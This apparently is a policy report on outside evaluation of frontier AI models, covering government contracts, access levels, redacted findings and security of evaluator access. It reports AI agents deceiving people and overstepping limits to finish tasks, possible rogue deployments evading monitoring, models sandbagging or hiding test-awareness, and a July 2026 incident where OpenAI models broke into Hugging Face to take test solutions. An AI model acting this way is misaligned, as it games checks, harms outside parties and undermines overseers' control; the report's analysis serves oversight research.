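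### A few organisations, many governments

One evaluator, METR, works with several government bodies. It belongs to NIST's consortium and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. It gives the EU AI Office technical help on loss of control under a paid contract, which METR says provides a small part of its income. UK AISI partners with METR, helps fund it, and has thanked it for help with the evaluation bounty. METR has also tested models in partnership with five large AI companies.

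Other specialists have several government customers too:

| Organisation | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Member of NIST's consortium and a California task force | Partner of UK AISI, which also funds it | Contractor on loss of control |
| SecureBio | Contractor to CAISI on biological risks | | Partner in the CBRN group |
| SaferAI | | Hired to review UK AISI's methods | Partner in the CBRN group |
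| Scale AI | Authorised evaluator | Similar work, by its own account | |

Scale also signed a memorandum with South Korea's AI Safety Institute in October 2025, according to Scale AI (2025). SaferAI's British contract was worth only £63,543, but it was important because UK AISI was paying an outsider to check its own methods for assessing risk. SaferAI was the only bidder, and DSIT (2025) again cited technical reasons for the lack of competition.

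Few people can write a good virology test, so three governments may learn more by sharing the best group of evaluators than by each using a weaker one. Results are also easier to compare if everyone uses the same test.

Governments that rely on the same tests risk making the same mistakes. SecureBio plans to fit its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework. If American officials also rely on that test and it misses an important skill, they and the Commission could both conclude that a model is harmless, and each might take the other's result as confirmation.

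### Speed and skill against dependence

Hiring outsiders made UK AISI faster. FutureHouse began work three weeks after winning its contract, and the institute could not have recruited a team of biologists in that time. Contractors can also supply what a government rarely needs all year round, such as a laboratory or thousands of novices.

Governments' dependence on suppliers is harder to measure. A supplier that has built one set of tests knows how they work, which gives it an advantage when the government wants the next. This may partly explain why Rethink Priorities, Deloitte and Pattern Labs all won repeat contracts, though they may also have done good work. The Commission has reduced one risk by requiring evaluations that are private to it. It should be able to keep using them if a contractor leaves, but it will still need someone who understands them well enough to update them.

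A government also needs staff who can recognise a bad test. UK AISI told Deloitte that it would give detailed guidance for every piece of work, and its own researchers met Pattern Labs weekly. The EU AI Office is in a weaker position because it has few testers, and its contractors will help decide which scenarios matter, how much capability is too much, how to measure it and how to report the result. If an official disagreed with METR about loss of control, the office might have no one else able to check who was right.

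European officials also depend heavily on American evaluators. FAR.AI, METR and EquiStamp are all based in the United States. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI. There is no sign that it has put similar pressure on evaluators, but it could try.

Britain is now paying to expand its domestic capacity to test AI. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a £10.5 million contract with NPL Management, which runs the country's National Physical Laboratory, to operate a new centre for four years from April 2026. The centre is to develop ways of testing AI, focusing on highly capable systems.

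## What do officials learn from evaluators who work with the companies?

Governments commission only part of the outside testing of frontier models. Developers arrange much of the rest by inviting an evaluator to examine a model before its release. Officials usually have no part in these arrangements and learn the results when the developer publishes them.

### From invitation to system card

In September 2026, METR published an assessment of how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Before the release, Anthropic gave METR access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten business days, and METR ran a few tests. But METR (2026) relied mainly on trends in earlier models and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted a summary for the system card and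 approved the final text after Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, so officials who read the card see only wording that both accepted.

Evaluators depend on companies' information partly because their own tests are becoming too easy. In June 2026, METR tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve, and METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, so an official who relies on the judgement is also trusting Anthropic.

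Evaluators also need permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. The contract clauses that OpenAI has made public require its written approval but do not limit its reasons for refusing to those two. They also make the terms of the agreement and everything an unreleased model produces confidential. One clause lets researchers publish non-commercial results from the public version of a model without approval, and disclose confidential information when a law or court order requires it. But none of these clauses lets an evaluator volunteer a finding to a safety institute. UK AISI and CAISI work with OpenAI directly, so this restriction probably matters most to other governments.

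"External testing" can mean several different things. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three purposes for it. Confirmation means checking whether the developer ran its own assessment properly and whether the results support its conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claims with different methods. Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. OpenAI also divides its outside work into three forms, which correspond roughly to these purposes:

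| OpenAI's form of outside work | Example | Purpose it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Outside teams used their own methods to test early versions of GPT-5 for skills such as hacking and deception | Robustness |
| Methodology review | Assessors reviewed OpenAI's experiments on how dangerous its open model gpt-oss could become | Confirmation |
| Probing by subject experts | Biologists tried their own scenarios on a model without refusals and scored how much it helped | Supplementation |

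An independent evaluation can reveal a danger that the developer's methods missed. A methodology review can find a badly designed test but, as the Forum points out, cannot catch mistakes the developer made while running it. Repeating the test would catch those mistakes, but outsiders would often need a nearly identical model and complete records of the original procedure, which are hard to get. Supplementation adds the least independent evidence because the experts mostly help with the developer's own assessment.

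OpenAI chose to have outsiders review its experiments on gpt-oss because few of them could have run such large experiments themselves. The company changed its method on the reviewers' advice, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Officials could therefore see whether the reviewers had made a difference, which a short summary of test results usually doesn't show.

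### The Frontier Risk Report

Developers write system cards about models they are releasing, but their staff may already be using more capable ones. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot to assess the risk of AI agents inside companies acting against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March.

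Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. After each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report.

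The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, but they had no right to approve or block the public report. METR notified them by sending a draft a week before publication, and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of them operates on its own and no human has allowed it or knows about it. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

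- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
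- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software, and found weaknesses in it.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

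METR's judgement is more useful to an official than a test score because it covers how bad the danger could be across four companies and takes their defences into account. But it applied only to February and March, and METR published it two months after that period ended. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

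Officials also could not learn which company had the weakest monitoring, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the participants. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it had approved the use of its information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. A company's absence from the report is therefore not evidence about its safety.

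### How fast is research accelerating at Anthropic?

By the autumn, METR had much deeper access to one of the four companies, Anthropic. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI, which bears directly on governments' worries about loss of control. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

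METR published its assessment on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

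The result depends a good deal on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

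METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought that other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If the effects of AI and the other factors simply add up, Anthropic would have been improving at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of twice the old rate.

News coverage left out some of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, and work that depends on choosing the right question may not have sped up as much.

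### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

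Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. That analysis is probably what officials most need, because they may have very little time to prepare unless progress is about to hit a limit.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the public report, and that may be right. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. So an official who read everything might be less sure than one who read only the conclusions.

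Anthropic's control over METR's text varied during 2026. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it did not redact anything. The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to the publication terms quoted in a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

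| METR's work in 2026 | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Could redact its own non-public information or withdraw, but not block the report |
| Summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card (September) | Could review and edit |
| Review of the risk report's section on misalignment (October) | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of research acceleration (November) | Could redact any non-public information |
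| Terms announced in October for the METR team | No veto; can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |

METR began the November assessment two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, which may be why the company could redact so much. If Anthropic applies the narrower categories strictly, future reports should contain more of the evidence. But a category such as model architecture could cover a lot of commercially sensitive information.

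### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey on the use of Anthropic's models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, questions and framing.

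The next dispute was about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic wrote in its August report that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this to investors.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could easily have thought the company was well short of two, when the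 gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty.

The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz.

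On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It said it had based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic may have been about to reach the same decision anyway.

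This is the clearest case so far of an invited evaluator telling officials something they could not have learned from the company's publications. Most of METR's evidence stayed private, but the few words and one figure it quoted were enough to show that the public version was worded more confidently than the private one.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Within days of METR's review, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. Evaluators' findings do not usually get such a visible response, according to *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study that Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. For the study, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about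 frontier models.

The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted only responses that the company had publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding.

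They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 percent. They also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86 percent can include findings that companies acted on, because the study counts a company as not having responded if it fixes a flaw quietly or announces a fix without crediting the evaluator. Companies have reasons to do both, since a detailed announcement can embarrass them or help attackers. Because the study covers published reports, it would also miss a problem that an evaluator reported privately and the company fixed before release. Companies sometimes act on what testers find, as OpenAI did when it fixed flaws in GPT-5 after UK AISI's tests.

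For an official, though, an undocumented fix is not much better than no fix, because the official has to decide whether a serious weakness still exists and in most of these cases could not find out from public information. Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Even just requiring companies to state publicly what they did about each serious finding would help, because officials could then tell which problems had been fixed.

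### Using a conclusion without its evidence

METR's estimate for Anthropic gives a regulator good reason to investigate, but it would be a weak basis for an order the company might challenge. The regulator could not check the calculation or answer an expert who interpreted the hidden data differently. It also could not assume that OpenAI or Google was accelerating at the same rate.

Officials cannot fill the gap by testing public models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at those models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos models. Adding its recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A government that waits for public models to show an acceleration will therefore probably notice it late.

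METR's table of redacted evidence may be more useful to a regulator than the estimate, because it shows what data to ask for. The European Commission could use its legal powers to demand the same kinds of data that METR saw. METR's staff, who also advise the EU AI Office, presumably can't pass on Anthropic's secrets, but they know which questions got useful answers.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to request METR's full report. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave the company a week to supply it or explain each redaction. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that the company broadly agreed with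 METR's conclusions, but that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She praised Anthropic's partnership with UK AISI, but did not offer to show the institute the evidence instead.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee in private. Anthropic's explanation does not address his argument. Publishing the data might well help its competitors and speed up the race that worries governments, but a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. The company could reasonably fear a leak, or doubt that MPs could interpret data that specialists disagreed about, but showing the evidence to technical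 staff at UK AISI would reduce both problems.

Mowshowitz has backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get round the company's refusal. But METR could see the data only because Anthropic agreed to show it, and a subpoena might make other developers less willing to invite an evaluator in.

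## What access do outside evaluators get?

METR's staff spent weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and saw much of its internal data. Most outside evaluators get far less, often just remote access to an unreleased model for a few days. Officials will find an evaluation's results hard to interpret if they don't know what access the evaluators had.

An outside evaluator needs to be able to use the model and to have information about it, such as what went into its training data and how the company's own tests turned out. It also needs time to build and repeat tests, enough computing power to run them, and permission to publish what it finds. A company can grant some of these kinds of access freely while restricting others.

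Computing budgets matter because some dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose an AI agent sabotages its task once in every 1,000 runs on average, and a company's usage cap allows an evaluator only 300 runs. The evaluator's chance of seeing any sabotage is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent. About three times in four, the evaluator would truthfully report seeing no sabotage. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs.

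### Black, grey and white boxes

Evaluators describe access to the model itself by how much of its workings they can see. With black-box access, they send the model questions and read its answers. With grey-box access, they can also see some of its workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word, or fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). With white-box access, they can examine and change what happens inside the model as it produces an answer. This includes its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) and its gradients (which show how small internal changes would alter the answer).

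Black-box access ranges from using a public chatbot as a customer to testing a "helpful-only" version of a model, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. An evaluator may also be able to turn off the filters around the model and read its raw chain of thought. This still counts as black-box access because the evaluator sees only text that the model has written.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap. They treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate things, and combine them into three access levels (AL):

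| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Answers, raw reasoning, helpful-only versions, filters on or off | Topics included in and left out of training, the developer's standing instructions to the model, brief statements about internal tests, how well the safeguards perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also how the company ran its tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
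| AL3 (white-box) | Also activations, gradients and the filters themselves | Also the detailed contents of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

The researchers match AL1 to the Code's standard of "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. They suggest AL1 for a minor update to a model, AL2 for a model significantly more capable than the last, and AL3 when the decision to release a model depends on the results.

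The paper also says that companies could offer AL2 now. That seems right, since companies had already offered fine-tuning and word probabilities on some models by 2023. AL3 is more speculative. The paper, which came out in January 2026, reports no known case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model.

Even AL1, the lowest level, is more than many evaluators get. It requires 20 business days of access, or about four weeks, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could truthfully say it had given black-box access to a helpful-only model and still fall short of AL1 because it allowed too little time. Officials would do better to ask about each part of access separately than to rely on one label.

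More of one kind of access can only partly make up for less of another. Evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities can measure directly how likely a particular short answer is, without asking the question thousands of times, which saves time and computing. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by asking questions, even for someone who has read all the documentation.

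### A biological test at each level

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model could help someone with little training produce a dangerous pathogen. If she has only the public version, it will probably refuse to answer her questions. She can report that the safeguards blocked her questions, but not whether the model could answer them without the safeguards.

At AL1, an evaluator can question a version of the model that does not refuse. If it answers expert questions well, she can conclude that the model has dangerous knowledge and that the public depends on its safeguards. She can then turn the filters back on to see how many of the same questions get through. A poor score is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, she may have asked in the wrong way, or the model may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose. Its written reasoning may help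 her tell which, if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answers.

At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on biology texts and test it again. If it still fails, she has better evidence that it lacks the ability. If it now succeeds, she has to work out whether the training brought out something the model already knew or taught it something new. She can also see how the filters responded to each question and answer, which helps her find their weak points.

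At AL3, she can check whether the developer removed the relevant research from the training data and look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. A low score would then be fairly strong evidence that the model is not dangerous in this way. But methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, so she could not completely rule out a hidden ability.

Deeper access matters most when a test finds nothing. One good answer from a black-box test is enough to show that a model has dangerous knowledge, but an evaluator needs much more evidence to show that the model lacks it.

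Even at AL3, the evaluator would need an uplift study with human participants to conclude that a novice would succeed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of the nine companies assessed had run such a study on its flagship model.

Evaluators who study deception have an even stronger case for seeing inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as it worked, which they could not have done if they had only been able to read it. When they removed passages saying that o3 might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent.

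Evaluators who read a model's reasoning can also miss its suspicion that it is being tested. When Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5 percent, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8 percent. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should get the same access as a company's own testers unless the company can show that outsiders do not need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule because it tests models for the leading companies, but the rule is sensible. Outsiders can hardly confirm a result that the company's staff could reach only by looking inside the model.

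### What companies provided in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the terms that companies gave outside evaluators. It drew on published documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Company and model | Deepest access to the model | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release version | No figure | Company reviews and may redact |
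| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only version, no filters | 2 to 3 weeks | Company approves work on unreleased models |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version, no filters | 3 to 5 weeks | Company's staff write the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only version, no filters | More than 5 weeks | Company reviews and may redact |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only version, no filters | No figure | Free after the model's release |

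The institute found no terms for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. None of the five companies in the table reported letting outsiders fine-tune the model or look inside it, so all the access in the table was black-box. The times are the longest that any evaluator got, and others may have had much less. Google and xAI gave evaluators higher usage limits than ordinary customers get, while Z.ai, a Chinese company, reported no limit.

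xAI reported the longest access, yet it did not name its evaluators, so nobody could ask them whether the terms were as good as they sound. The institute's expert panel gave xAI a failing grade for safety overall in July 2026. Favourable terms are therefore weak evidence that a company takes testing seriously.

Google's outside evaluators could choose their own methods, but they handed their raw data to the company, whose staff judged how serious each problem was and wrote the reports. An official who reads those reports learns Google's opinion of the evidence, which may differ from the evaluators'. OpenAI has the power to approve publications, but one of the contract clauses it has published ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, the company will probably have replaced the model several times.

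Evaluators seem to have had less time in 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published that July, some testers reported getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often had to share a single interface with other testers and soon reached its usage cap, so they could not run large tests in the time available. Axios did not say how many testers had this experience, and some evaluators had longer. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 that September, though this was still only half the time deemed appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's Code.

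Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about these flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the deadlines are short and the interfaces limited because companies grant access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Companies that sign the EU's Code commit to giving evaluators enough access and time, but elsewhere an evaluator who complains about the terms may not be invited back.

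Even a long test may come too late if the company's staff are already using the model. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's outside tests finished only after a period of broad internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad intentions could do harm during training or internal testing. He and some other evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training.

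### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it indefinitely and train away its safeguards. Even grey-box access can reveal valuable secrets, since researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a commercial model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies might also accidentally pass one company's know-how to another.

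Some of the material evaluators handle is dangerous in itself, such as a record of successful attacks or a helpful-only version of a model that is good at hacking. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a longer test may delay a release.

The Frontier Model Forum wants the timing and depth of an evaluator's access to depend on the model, the risk, how the developer will release the model and how well qualified the evaluator is. This is reasonable, but under voluntary arrangements the developer decides how to weigh these factors, and it has an interest in how much access evaluators get.

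RUSI, a British defence think tank, has tried to set out the risks more systematically. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of frontier AI companies. Google supported the project. The result is a matrix that rates eight types of access against eight security risks. These are some of the ratings:

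| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Results of evaluations | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

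Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, while asking questions and seeing evaluation results are among the least risky. Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open too long make every type riskier.

A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, not that the attack is likely. The ratings are based on published research, reported incidents and the experts' judgement, and the paper calls them indicative. They do not measure how much risk an evaluator adds beyond what the public can already do. For example, asking the model questions is rated "high" for bypassing safeguards, but every customer can do that. An evaluator adds risk mainly when it has a version of the model with weaker safeguards or keeps careless records of what worked.

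Few of the incidents in the report involved evaluators. The incidents include an employee's alleged theft of secrets and the alleged misuse of a commercial interface to copy a model. In the most relevant case, in 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to hand out copies of a model, but it is weak evidence about the risk of letting evaluators use one on the developer's own servers.

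The proposed safeguards for each risk are technical, procedural and contractual. To prevent theft, evaluators could work with the weights only in sealed environments that block exports. The developer would log their sessions, and both sides would agree on security checks for staff. Hardware keys would protect against stolen passwords, and accounts would expire automatically. Contracts could also require an evaluator to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. The proposals include no similar duty to tell a government, so officials could find out later than the developer.

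RUSI's report adopts the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, so that everyone can use the same terms. But it puts raw reasoning in AL2, while they put it in AL1. If a company promised an evaluator AL1 access, the company and the evaluator could therefore disagree about whether that included raw reasoning, which is one of the most useful things to see.

### The Hugging Face breach

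RUSI's matrix focuses on what people might do with access to a model, but a model can also do harm during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking skills in what it described as a highly isolated environment (OpenAI, 2026). For the test, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The models reached the internet and took test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, apparently to cheat on the test. They carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later found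 that its models had also entered a few accounts on other services, some during other evaluations.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the most that the models could do, and outside evaluators ask for the same conditions for the same reason. The breach is a reason to doubt that a model is safe just because it stays with its developer. It is not evidence that outsiders are careless, because no outside evaluator took part in the test. But a small non-profit would probably find it even harder than OpenAI to contain such a model, so evaluators who want access to the most capable systems will need much better security than a contract and a password.

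Some developers may not take the danger seriously enough either. When Canal brought up the cost of buying unpublished software flaws, one frontier AI company told him that its model could simply look for new ones on the open internet. Chan thinks that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would help, but that it is hard to build a secure environment for something much smarter than its builders.

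### Can secure facilities satisfy both sides?

An evaluator can fine-tune a model or read its word probabilities without having a copy of it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator send instructions through a special interface. The probabilities could still leak some information, but the developer could limit how many it returns and log every request. This kind of access would be enough for AL2 and for much of the biological test described above.

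White-box work is harder remotely, because the evaluator's software has to examine the running model and may need to change it. The evaluator could instead work on the developer's premises, on isolated machines and with screened staff. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and similar controls for outside reviewers. METR's work inside Anthropic shows that at least one frontier developer will accept outsiders on these terms. But an evaluator who uses the developer's machines has to trust that the model on them is the one the company will release.

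Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass. Google and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor keep what evaluators type, and OpenAI offered the same on request where it was technically feasible. Evaluators mostly have to trust the companies on this. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that even its owner cannot look into, could in principle hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. But such tools are not yet efficient enough for evaluators to rely on for very large models, and they require all parties to be online at the same time.

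A government could also provide the facility where outside evaluators test models. AI companies already give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. A safety institute could let private evaluators work alongside its staff. The evaluators would then depend less on the developer, but they might need permission to publish from both the government and the company.

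Remote interfaces could therefore settle much of the dispute over biological and cyber tests, and supervised work on site could allow some white-box testing. Neither would solve the other problems evaluators describe, such as short tests. Giving an evaluator two more weeks on an interface they already use would add little to the risk of theft, so security is a weak reason to limit a test to five days. The cost of supervision and pressure to meet a release date are more plausible reasons, and a government that wants better evidence could reasonably ask companies to accept that cost and a later release.

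Security is a better reason to restrict publication, but it justifies withholding only some results. Canada's safety institute has proposed a sensible compromise, which the AI Security Institute summarises. Evaluators would be as open as possible about the purpose and methods of their tests but withhold sensitive chemical, biological and cyber data and details of jailbreaks. A company could accept this rule, protect its trade secrets separately, and give up its power to approve whatever else evaluators publish.

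## How can an official tell whether an outside result is sound?

Even an evaluator with plenty of time and deep access can get a misleading result. An official usually cannot repeat the test, but can check whether it was the right kind of test for the claim and whether the evaluator looked for the errors that most often distort results.

### What is the test meant to show?

According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), most test results support a claim about what a model can do at its best, how models compare, or how well safeguards hold. Each kind of claim needs a different harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which a model acts in a test) and a different budget of time, money, attempts and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

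| Claim | Harness | Budget | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this at its best | The strongest that a capable user could plausibly use | What that user could plausibly spend | Off, if possible |
| Model A is better than model B | The same for both, or a fixed set chosen in advance | The same for both | The same for both |
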